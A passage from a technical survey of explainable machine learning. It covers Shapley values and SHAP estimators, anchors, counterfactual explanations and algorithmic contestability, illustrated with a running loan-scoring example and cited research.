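Listing every order soon becomes impractical, so the usual formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before feature i:

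φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

As before, v(S) is the score when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the analyst replaces the rest. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for joining first, 1/3 for joining last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of joining second. Changing a single feature of the real application measures only the effect of joining last, so it shows no effect for debt or postcode in the either-enough model.

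### The properties that single it out

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, list four properties that no other rule has in combination:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole gap, so the explanation leaves nothing unaccounted for. This is the completeness property described earlier.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get equal attributions, whatever their names or positions in the table.
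- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs. For example, the explanation of two trees added together must equal the sum of the two trees' explanations.

Additivity is the least obvious of these requirements for an explanation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that without it, one could split the gap equally among all features that have any effect. Income and debt would then get 0.4 each in the debt-only model. Additivity rules this out, because the score is the sum of an income part and a debt part, and explaining the parts separately gives 0.2 and 0.6. Most people would want that answer for a weighted sum. Additivity is harder to justify for a model built on interactions, which has no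 natural parts to add.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) restated the result with three properties: efficiency, zero attribution for absent features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, its attribution doesn't fall. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that symmetry is still needed, although Lundberg and Lee had said these three properties made it redundant. Of the four properties, only symmetry requires the analyst to average over orders. Using the fixed order I, D, P for every prediction satisfies the other three, but gives postcode the whole 0.6 in the both-needed model.

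### From game theory to SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to correct a fault in earlier methods, which hid one feature at a time. Their example is the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either input leaves the result at 1, so those methods would assign no importance to either. If both inputs are hidden and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4, and revealing either one raises it to 1. Shapley values divide this difference of 1/4 equally, so each input gets 1/8.

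Their earlier method computed v(S) by retraining the classifier on only the features in S, which requires the training data and a new model for every set. The 2010 version keeps the original model and fills in the features missing from S by sampling uniformly from all possible values, so it needs only black-box access.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended this method. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee named the result SHAP and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction with a weighted sum of features that are either present or absent. They argued that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have the desired properties. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Shapley values became widely used in machine learning after their paper and its Python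 library appeared.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two stories. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned $1 for each correct answer by its top scorer, or $5 in total. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The answers of 52 participants agreed with SHAP much better than with the competing method. This is some evidence that Shapley's division matches ordinary ideas of fair credit, but it doesn't show that people who read SHAP values understand the model.

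### The loan example under three replacement rules

The table gives the attributions of I, D and P, in that order, for the applicant with a score of 0.9.

| Model | Baseline of 0 | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-only | 0.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Postcode-only | 0.2, 0, 0.6 | 0.1, 0, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Both-needed | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.1, 0.15, 0.15 |
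| Either-enough | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.1, 0.15, 0.15 |

The marginal and conditional rules both start from the average score of 0.5, so the attributions add up to 0.4. In the both-needed model, fixing low debt under the marginal rule leaves the average at 0.5, because only half of the drawn postcodes are favoured. Fixing the postcode as well raises it to 0.8. Debt therefore adds 0 or 0.3 depending on the order, for an average of 0.15.

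Debt and postcode can each be inferred from the other, so under the conditional rule, whichever is added first raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 and the other adds nothing. This happens in all four models, so postcode gets half of that increase, 0.15, even in the debt-only model, which doesn't use it.

The first two rules identify the debt-only and postcode-only models. But neither rule distinguishes the both-needed model from the either-enough model, even though a single change affects those two models in opposite ways.

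### Interaction values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation shows how the two models come to have the same Shapley values. They write the gap as a sum of terms, with one for each feature alone and one for each group of features. A group's term is whatever its members add together beyond the terms of the smaller groups inside it. Each feature's Shapley value is its own term plus an equal share of the term of every group it belongs to. With a baseline of all zeros, the terms for debt and postcode are:

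| Model | D alone | P alone | D and P together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-only | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode-only | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both-needed | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Either-enough | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

In the either-enough model, the separate terms count the same 0.6 twice, and the negative group term corrects for this. Debt gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, the same as in the both-needed model, where it gets half of 0.6.

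A Shapley interaction value summarises this joint effect for a pair of features i and j:

φᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)], summed over all sets S that contain neither.

For debt and postcode, it is 0.6 in the both-needed model and −0.6 in the either-enough model. A positive value means the features reinforce each other, and a negative value means they partly substitute for each other. With marginal replacement, the values are 0.3 and −0.3, so the lender can still tell the models apart. With conditional replacement, the value is −0.3 for all four models, including the two that use only one of the features, because knowing either feature makes the other redundant.

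The drawback is the number of values to compute and read. A model with 101 features has 5,050 pairs, and 166,650 groups of three.

### Estimating the values

Computing exact Shapley values requires v(S) for all 2^d feature sets. The loan example has only eight sets, but 79 features give about 6 × 10²³, so most methods estimate the values from a sample of sets.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko sample orders. To estimate the attribution of one feature, their algorithm:

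1. draws a random order of the features and a random background record;
2. gives the record the explained case's values for all features that come before the chosen one;
3. runs the model on this record twice, with and without the explained case's value for the chosen feature;
4. takes the difference, and averages such differences over many draws.

If the output is a probability, about 65,000 draws per feature are enough, even in the worst case, to bring 99% of attributions within 0.01 of their true values. In experiments, about 1,000 draws gave a reasonably low error. Computation still takes longer with more features, and for one model with 279 features, a single explanation took more than an hour on a laptop of the time.

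KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the attributions together with one weighted regression. As in LIME, the surrogate is a weighted sum of features that are present or absent. A set that keeps k of the d features has the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. If the regression includes every set, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With ten features, a set that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a set that keeps five has about 0.0014. LIME, by contrast, gives high weights only to sets that keep nearly everything. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the surrogate has to match both the baseline and the explained prediction.

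For the both-needed model with a baseline of all zeros, the fitted surrogate is 0.1 + 0.2I + 0.3D + 0.3P. It gives the right score for the baseline and the applicant but is wrong by 0.3 for four of the six inputs in between. The attributions add up to the correct total even when they are individually badly wrong because too few samples were used, so a correct total is no evidence that the estimates are accurate.

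KernelSHAP can be slow because, under the marginal rule, computing each v(S) requires averaging predictions over a set of background records. One R package uses 200 background records by default. Evaluating 1,000 feature sets then takes 200,000 predictions, or about 43 minutes at TabICL's speed of 77 predictions a second.

Access to a model's internals can remove the need for sampling. TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees, follows the applicant's branch wherever a tree splits on a kept feature. Where the tree splits on a replaced feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that took each. Kumar and colleagues classify this as a form of conditional replacement, although it gives no credit to a feature that no tree uses.

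The result can depend on the tree's structure. Suppose a tree for the both-needed model splits on debt first and then on postcode. All the training records that reach the second split have a favoured postcode, so debt gets 0.3 and postcode gets 0. A tree that splits on postcode first gives 0 to debt and 0.3 to postcode, although both trees make the same prediction for every input. A later version of TreeSHAP avoids this problem by using marginal replacement. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several other types of model, including linear models and graph neural networks.

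The best recent black-box estimators fit more flexible models than a weighted sum to the sampled values of v. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) introduced RegressionMSR, which fits boosted trees, computes their Shapley values and then corrects for the trees' errors.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) introduces OddSHAP, which uses the fact that Shapley values depend only on the differences between v(S) and the value of S's complement (the set of all the other features). Adding the same amount to both leaves every Shapley value unchanged. Researchers already knew that sampling a set together with its complement reduced the error, and this result explains why. OddSHAP uses boosted trees to find the important combinations of features, then fits a regression with only the terms that affect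 these differences.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators, allowing each about 100 evaluations of v per feature. The table shows the average squared error of four of them on half of the datasets. LeverageSHAP is an improved version of KernelSHAP. The outputs have different scales, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Features | Evaluations of v | Sampling orders | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
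|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a language model | 14 | 1,440 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| NHANES, a health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, at 1.5, though it did not rank first on every dataset. On the health survey, the typical error (the square root of the figures above) was about 0.06 for sampling orders and under 0.01 for OddSHAP.

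All of these methods choose feature sets by a scheme fixed in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of sets based on earlier results, using a statistical model to predict which pair would reduce the uncertainty most. This extra calculation takes time. But when a single evaluation of v takes at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough, ShapleyOG has on average a lower error than the leading fixed schemes for the same total computing time.

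The statistical model also estimates how uncertain the attributions are, which a single run of most estimators doesn't do. *Verified SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP 100 times to measure how much its estimates varied, which took between 123 and 351 seconds on three datasets. The paper's own method calculates guaranteed bounds on the attributions, but only for neural networks whose internals are available.

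### Objections and replies

More accurate estimates don't help if v is a poor choice. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the uniqueness proof assumes v is given, whereas researchers use many versions of it. Each version has its own unique Shapley values, as the three columns of the loan table show, so the lender can't use the proof to choose a column. The four properties also apply to v, which may behave differently from the model. For example, a feature the model ignores can still change v under the conditional rule, so it can get credit without breaking the dummy property.

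They tested this on a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes from ten features, only three of which it used. The conditional rule gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. With noise, no two patients have exactly the same value for any feature, so fixing any one feature leaves only the explained patient in the average. Whichever feature joins first gets the whole gap between that patient's prediction and the average prediction, and each feature joins first equally often. Counting similar patients as matches reduces the problem, but the result then depends on how similar they have to be.

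To fix this, Sundararajan and Najmi use a single baseline input, a method they call Baseline Shapley. They add to the original four properties, apply the full list directly to the model, and prove that only Baseline Shapley satisfies it. One added property is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change its attribution. Another is that raising a feature's value doesn't lower its attribution if the score never falls as that feature rises. The additions are necessary because many methods satisfy the original four properties when features vary continuously. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zeros, Baseline Shapley gives attributions of 170 and 46, while integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a straight line from the baseline, gives 180 and 36.

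The analyst still has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility, since a lender can keep age out of the explanation by setting the baseline's age to the applicant's own. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a single baseline input as arbitrary and the average output as more intuitive. But Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no case with the average output. In the loan example, the average score is 0.5, and no applicant has that score.

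Kumar and colleagues also object that conditional attributions depend on which columns the analyst includes. If the lender explains the debt-only model using only income and debt, debt gets 0.3. Adding the postcode column reduces this to 0.15, although the model hasn't changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different figures. Asymmetric Shapley values, one proposed remedy, use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If low debt leads people to move to the favoured area, debt always joins before postcode and gets the whole 0.3. This method gives up symmetry and requires knowing which features cause which.

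Kumar and colleagues also raise an objection that applies even when the features are independent. If a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, every feature gets f(x)/d, whatever its value. With two features, x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the score is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. They conclude that Shapley values are uninformative for such models. An equal split seems defensible as a measure of contribution, because the average score drops to zero when either feature is replaced. But it hides that the score is 100 times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁.

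Amoukou and Brunel object that Shapley values can credit features that play no part in the explained prediction. Their function from the previous section outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is negative and x₃ + x₄ when it is positive. Suppose each happens half the time. For a case with negative x₆, only x₁ and x₂ affect the output. But in half of the orders, x₃ is added before x₆, while x₆ is still drawn at random and is positive half the time. So x₃ is credited with a quarter of the difference between its value and its average, and x₁ with three quarters of its own difference. A defender can reply that the gap being divided is measured from the average case, for which x₃ does matter, but the result still misleads someone who wants to know which features were used in this case.

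*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) make a related objection using logic. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that fixes the prediction. The second paper proves that, for yes/no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Some disagreement is to be expected, because this definition concerns sufficiency and Shapley values measure contribution, but it is a serious problem for anyone who uses SHAP to decide which features to investigate first.

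### What a SHAP value means

With a baseline of all zeros, a SHAP value of 0.3 for debt means that switching debt from zero to the applicant's value raised the score by 0.3 on average across all the orders in which the features could be switched. Marginal replacement also averages over the background records.

Under either of these rules, an exact nonzero value proves that the model uses the feature for at least some inputs, because an unused feature always gets zero. If the lender finds a marginal value of 0.15 for postcode, it can rule out the debt-only model. However, the model may use the feature only for inputs that never occur in practice, and a small estimated value could be sampling error.

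A feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when the model uses it. Suppose a score is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. If both are present and the baseline has neither, each feature adds 1 when it joins first and subtracts 1 when it joins second. These contributions average to zero for both features, yet removing either one would change the score from 0 to 1.

A SHAP value also doesn't show what would happen if the feature changed. In Lundberg and Lee's other example, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. When both are present, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, but curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5 rather than lower it by 1. Nor does a positive value mean that increasing the feature would raise the score. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the score is 2 − (x − 1)²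 and the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an attribution of 2 but already has the highest possible score. A feature can also change the score without affecting the decision, as income does in all four loan models.

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, say that SHAP is often considered the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. In one of their examples, a patient's predicted risk of heart disease is about 19 percentage points below the average prediction, and chest pain type contributes −15 points. They rightly warn against interpreting such figures as causal effects.

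They also write, mistakenly, that SHAP assumes features contribute independently to predictions. Shapley values include the effects of interactions and divide them among the features involved. Statistical independence between features matters for the choice between the marginal and conditional rules.

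## Rules and smallest changes: anchors and counterfactual explanations

Income affects the score in all four loan models, and the applicant's high income gets a positive attribution, but income never changes a decision. A refused applicant who relied on attributions could spend years trying to earn more when that would not get them a loan. Anchors and counterfactual explanations avoid this problem by explaining the decision rather than the score. An anchor is a short rule that nearly guarantees the decision, and a counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that gets a different decision.

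### Precision and coverage

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses a weakness of LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers. A LIME explanation doesn't show which other cases it applies to. After seeing that "not" has a positive weight in "This movie is not bad.", a reader may expect the word to count in favour of the next review too, even if it says "not good". The anchor for the first review is the rule that the text contains both "not" and "bad", so the reader can see that it doesn't cover the second.

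A rule A is a list of conditions that the explained input x satisfies. Let z be a randomly changed version of x, and let f stand for the decision. Two numbers describe the rule:

- Precision is the share of changed inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as x: prec(A) = Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A].
- Coverage is the share of all changed inputs that satisfy the rule: cov(A) = Pr[z satisfies A].

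A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. If several rules qualify, the one with the largest coverage is best.

Both numbers depend on how the analyst changes the input. For tables, the method keeps the features in the rule and copies all the others together from one real record, which is marginal replacement. For text, it swaps the words outside the rule for similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it covers everything outside the rule with another picture.

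In the loan example, whether "D = 1" is an anchor depends on the choice of inputs. The table gives the precision of three rules for the approved applicant with I = D = P = 1. In the independent rows, each feature outside the rule is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Rule | Inputs | Debt-only | Postcode-only | Both-needed | Either-enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | Real applicants | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
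| P = 1 | Real applicants | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D = 1 | Independent | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| P = 1 | Independent | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| D = 1 and P = 1 | Independent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On real applicants, "D = 1" is a perfect anchor even for the model that ignores debt. With independent features, the best anchor is "D = 1" for the debt-only model, "P = 1" for the postcode-only model, and "D = 1 and P = 1" for the both-needed model. The either-enough model has two equally good anchors, "D = 1" and "P = 1". If the lender sees only "D = 1", it can't tell this model from the debt-only one. Income isn't in any of the best rules, because adding "I = 1" would halve the coverage without raising the precision.

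### Searching for an anchor

With one possible condition per feature, there are again 2^d combinations, so the method builds rules up gradually:

1. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. It creates candidates by adding one more condition that is true of x.
3. It queries the model on changed inputs to estimate each candidate's precision, and keeps the best candidates.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, and finally returns the qualifying rule with the largest coverage.

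For the both-needed model with independent features, the empty rule has a precision of 25%. Adding either "D = 1" or "P = 1" raises it to 50%, and adding the other raises it to 100%.

Most of the effort goes into step 3. Testing every candidate on the same number of inputs would waste queries on obviously bad rules, so Ribeiro and colleagues use KL-LUCB, an algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In its simplest form, it compares the candidate with the highest estimated precision to the rival with the highest upper confidence limit. It tests each on one more input, updates the limits, and repeats until the rival's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the leader's lower limit. A rule then qualifies as an anchor only if its precision reaches τ with at least 95% probability.

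The full version of the search keeps ten rules at each step, because a search that kept only one could never undo a bad early choice. It also drops any rule that covers less than the best anchor found so far, since adding conditions can only shrink a rule's coverage. Explanations in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs.

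For text, the standard software looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, according to *A Sea of Words* (2022), because estimating coverage is slow and requires a collection of texts, which the user may not have. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives the same justification as the original paper, that shorter rules tend to cover more. But a rule with one rare word may cover fewer texts than a rule with two common ones.

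### Anchors for real models

Ribeiro and colleagues explained boosted trees that predicted whether LendingClub loans would go bad. For one borrower, a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough to predict a bad loan. For another, the rule for a good loan combined a FICO score between 649 and 699 with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000. An anchor can also expose odd behaviour. When a model for answering questions about a photo returned "dog" for "What animal is featured in this picture?", the anchor was the single word "What". The model also returned "dog" for "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

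Anchors are less useful for borderline cases. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction. His anchor set conditions on nine of the twelve features. A rule that lists every feature of the input always qualifies as an anchor, but it applies to hardly anyone else.

In one study, 26 students predicted what a model would do in new cases, and could answer "I don't know". After one explanation of an income model, students shown an anchor were right in 100% of the cases they answered, compared with 68% for students shown a LIME explanation. But the anchor group answered only 43% of the cases, while the LIME group answered 89%. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 87% and 90%. On a model of reoffending, the groups were about equally accurate after one explanation,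 and the anchor group was much more accurate after two. The clearest benefit of anchors seems to be that people knew when not to guess.

### Counterfactuals as an optimisation problem

A counterfactual explanation is usually more useful to a refused loan applicant than an anchor is. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who earns £30,000 a year and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The applicant can understand this without knowing how the model works.

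Ideally, the changed input x′ is as close as possible to the original x. Wachter and colleagues search for it by solving

arg min over x′ of the maximum over λ of: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f is the score again, y′ is the score that the applicant needs, and d measures distance. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the original input. The analyst starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, and repeats this with larger values until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

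They solved the problem with Adam, a gradient-based algorithm for training neural networks, so their procedure needs more than black-box access, despite the paper's title. An analyst with only black-box access can still find counterfactuals by trying changes and checking the decision, but this may take many more queries.

### Which change is the smallest?

The result depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by a measure of how much the feature normally varies:

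d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the feature's values from their own median. Extreme values have less influence on it than on the standard deviation.

They compared ways of measuring distance on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their law school entrance exam score and their race. The network predicted a below-average result for one Black student. The table shows what would have had to be different for the network to predict an average result.

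| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original values) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, scaled by spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first distance treats one grade point like one exam point, although grades vary over a much smaller range. It therefore produces a grade average above the usual maximum of 4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Scaling fixes this, and using absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanation fits in one sentence.

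All three counterfactuals for this student change race, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on it. If changing race had made no difference, leaving it alone would have given a closer counterfactual. But an unchanged feature may still have affected the decision, as Wachter and colleagues warn. None of the final counterfactuals for the white students changed their race, even though the network was the same.

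Researchers can often change an image classifier's answer by altering many pixels so slightly that people barely notice. The altered image, called an adversarial example, is technically a counterfactual, but it doesn't give a person a usable reason for the decision. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the changed input has to be realistic as well as close to the original, and that counterfactuals weren't yet reliable explanations for images.

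### Several valid answers

Even with a fixed distance measure, there can be more than one closest counterfactual. The table shows the smallest changes that reverse the decision for the approved loan applicant and for a refused applicant with a high income, high debt and an unfavoured postcode. Distance here is the number of features changed.

| Model | Approved applicant (D = P = 1) | Refused applicant (D = P = 0) |
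|---|---|---|
| Debt-only | Change D | Change D |
| Postcode-only | Change P | Change P |
| Both-needed | Change either D or P | Change both |
| Either-enough | Change both | Change either D or P |

Debt and postcode have the same Shapley values in the both-needed and either-enough models, but the counterfactuals differ. For the approved applicant, the counterfactual changes one feature in the both-needed model and two in the either-enough model. The anchors show the reverse pattern when the features are independent, with two conditions in the both-needed model and one in the either-enough model. If the lender accepts only counterfactuals with combinations of features found among real applicants, the counterfactuals no longer differ between the models, because the nearest real person with a different decision always differs in both debt and postcode.

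When two counterfactuals tie for the smallest change, neither is more correct. Larger changes can also be valid, and are often more useful. An applicant who can't move house may prefer a counterfactual about debt, even if a change of postcode counts as smaller. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by which features those people can change.

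### Recourse

Recourse means giving people a way to get a better decision in future. A counterfactual is only a first step towards it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a job applicant can't act on the information that being three years younger would have secured an interview. Features also affect one another, but most counterfactuals treat them as independent. A higher income, for example, may increase savings. Some researchers therefore propose recommending actions instead of new feature values, and using a causal model to work out how each action would affect other features.

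Recourse can also get applicants approved without making them more likely to repay, as moving to the favoured area would under the postcode-only model.

### Explanations that look wrong

Someone who thinks the refusal was a mistake will want to contest it rather than follow advice on how to change. Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would help with this too. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined when explanations give good grounds for reversing a decision and found that they mostly do not.

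They judge the lender by its own policy, which is to approve everyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold. Let p(x) be the true probability for people with features x, and p̂(x) the model's estimate. They distinguish several kinds of error:

- A decision is mistaken given the features if the true probability for the applicant's real features and the model's estimate for the recorded ones are on opposite sides of the threshold.
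- There is a mistaken decision nearby if some input within a small distance ε of the applicant's gets a decision that is mistaken in this sense.
- There is an inaccurate estimate nearby if p̂ differs from p for some input within that distance.

If an approved applicant later loses their job and defaults, that doesn't make the approval a mistake given the features, because the lender accepted that risk when it chose the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues have a separate category for decisions that turn out not to match what the person does.

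If the record is accurate, a mistaken decision about the applicant implies a mistaken decision nearby, which implies an inaccurate estimate nearby. Neither implication holds in reverse. Almost every model is wrong somewhere, so an error nearby is weak evidence about the applicant's own case.

One of their examples uses German credit data. A decision tree refused an application for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved it for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, implying that a larger request made the applicant a safer borrower. This was the most extreme case among the refused applicants, and the tree was a poor model. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

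If such similar applications deserve the same decision, the mistake could be either the refusal or the approval at 1,382. In the second case, the lender should have refused both.

Freiesleben and colleagues use one artificial model to prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. Each applicant has a single feature x, which equals their true probability of repaying. The model estimates this probability as 2x for x up to 0.5 and 2 − 2x above that. The approval threshold is 0.5, so the model approves applicants with x between 0.25 and 0.75. "Nearby" means within 0.1.

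| Applicant | Explanation | Intuition it offends | What is actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2, refused | Counterfactual: approval at 0.26 | Similar people should get the same decision | The approval at 0.26; the refusal is right |
| x = 0.6, approved | LIME: a slope of −2 | A higher x should help | The estimates; every decision nearby is right |
| x = 0.55, approved | Anchor: anyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets a loan | Nobody below 0.5 should get a loan | Approvals just below 0.5; this approval is right |

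The LIME result is the weakest of the three because it doesn't establish even one mistaken decision nearby, and it establishes an inaccurate estimate only if the surrogate fits the model well enough. All three arguments also depend on the intuition being correct, and it may not be. For example, a lender can rightly approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old.

The anchor case has an exception when a refused applicant meets a condition that really is sufficient for approval, because the refusal is then mistaken. But this follows from the condition and the refusal alone, so the anchor adds nothing.

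The postcode-only model can make a correct decision for a bad reason. A refused applicant with high debt learns that they would have got the loan with a favoured postcode, and reasonably objects. But if low debt makes people repay, the refusal is still right by the lender's own policy.

### Evidence that a decision was mistaken

Freiesleben and colleagues find three kinds of evidence more convincing. The first is disagreement among the equally good models of a Rashomon set. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

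This is a good reason for a second look, but not for automatic reversal. The smaller share can't exceed 50%, so the guaranteed minimum never shows that a mistake is more likely than not. Equally good models can also share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are correct.

The second kind is an error in the applicant's data. If the lender recorded high debt for someone with low debt, and the model approves the corrected record, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To find such errors, applicants need to see their data and try other values in the model. Such an error is probably the strongest evidence of the three kinds, and the easiest to check.

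The third is relevant evidence that the model didn't consider. For example, a student flagged for cheating by a detection program could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that ideal decisions based on more features are wrong no more often on average. The theorem holds for a threshold of 50% but can fail for others. Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability above 90%, and every applicant has 95%. The lender approves everyone and is wrong 5% of the time. New evidence then divides the applicants into two equal groups with probabilities of 100% and 90%. The lender now refuses the second group, nine in ten of whom would have repaid, and is wrong 45% of the time. However, a 90% threshold implies that a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, and if errors are weighted that way, more evidence can't make ideal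 decisions worse on average. In practice, the lender has no model that includes the new evidence, so the two sides have to negotiate.

### Reversing a decision or only reviewing it

Huang and Grote set a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues, who ask what would justify reversing a decision. Huang and Grote ask only whether information is good enough to trigger a review. They also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If a job applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, Huang and Grote consider that sufficient grounds to demand a review, even if some other change, such as an extra year of experience, was smaller.

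The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A counterfactual that changes only a forbidden feature shows a problem with the decision, whether or not the person was qualified. One that merely looks strange, like the loan of 1,382, is a reason to investigate.

Finding the right counterfactual is harder. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can pick those that suit it. Forbidden features also need to be checked in combination, because someone might be refused an interview for being a Black woman even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 31 with five features.

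In other cases, Huang and Grote reach much the same view as Freiesleben and colleagues. They imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan, presumably since vegan diets are often low in iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual shows which pattern the model relied on, but he needs medical knowledge to see why that pattern fails for him. They also imagine a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual might happen to mention that ratio, but showing her the record would be much easier.

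Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law. The number is limited because unrestricted queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Case workers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is reasonable.

### The EU's right to an explanation

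In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice recognised such a right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

The Court of Justice ruled that people subject to such decisions can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let them understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation is meant to enable people to express their view and contest the decision.

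The Court of Justice said that, for credit profiling, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment didn't make counterfactuals compulsory. Another part of the same GDPR article gives people access to their data so that they can check it for errors.

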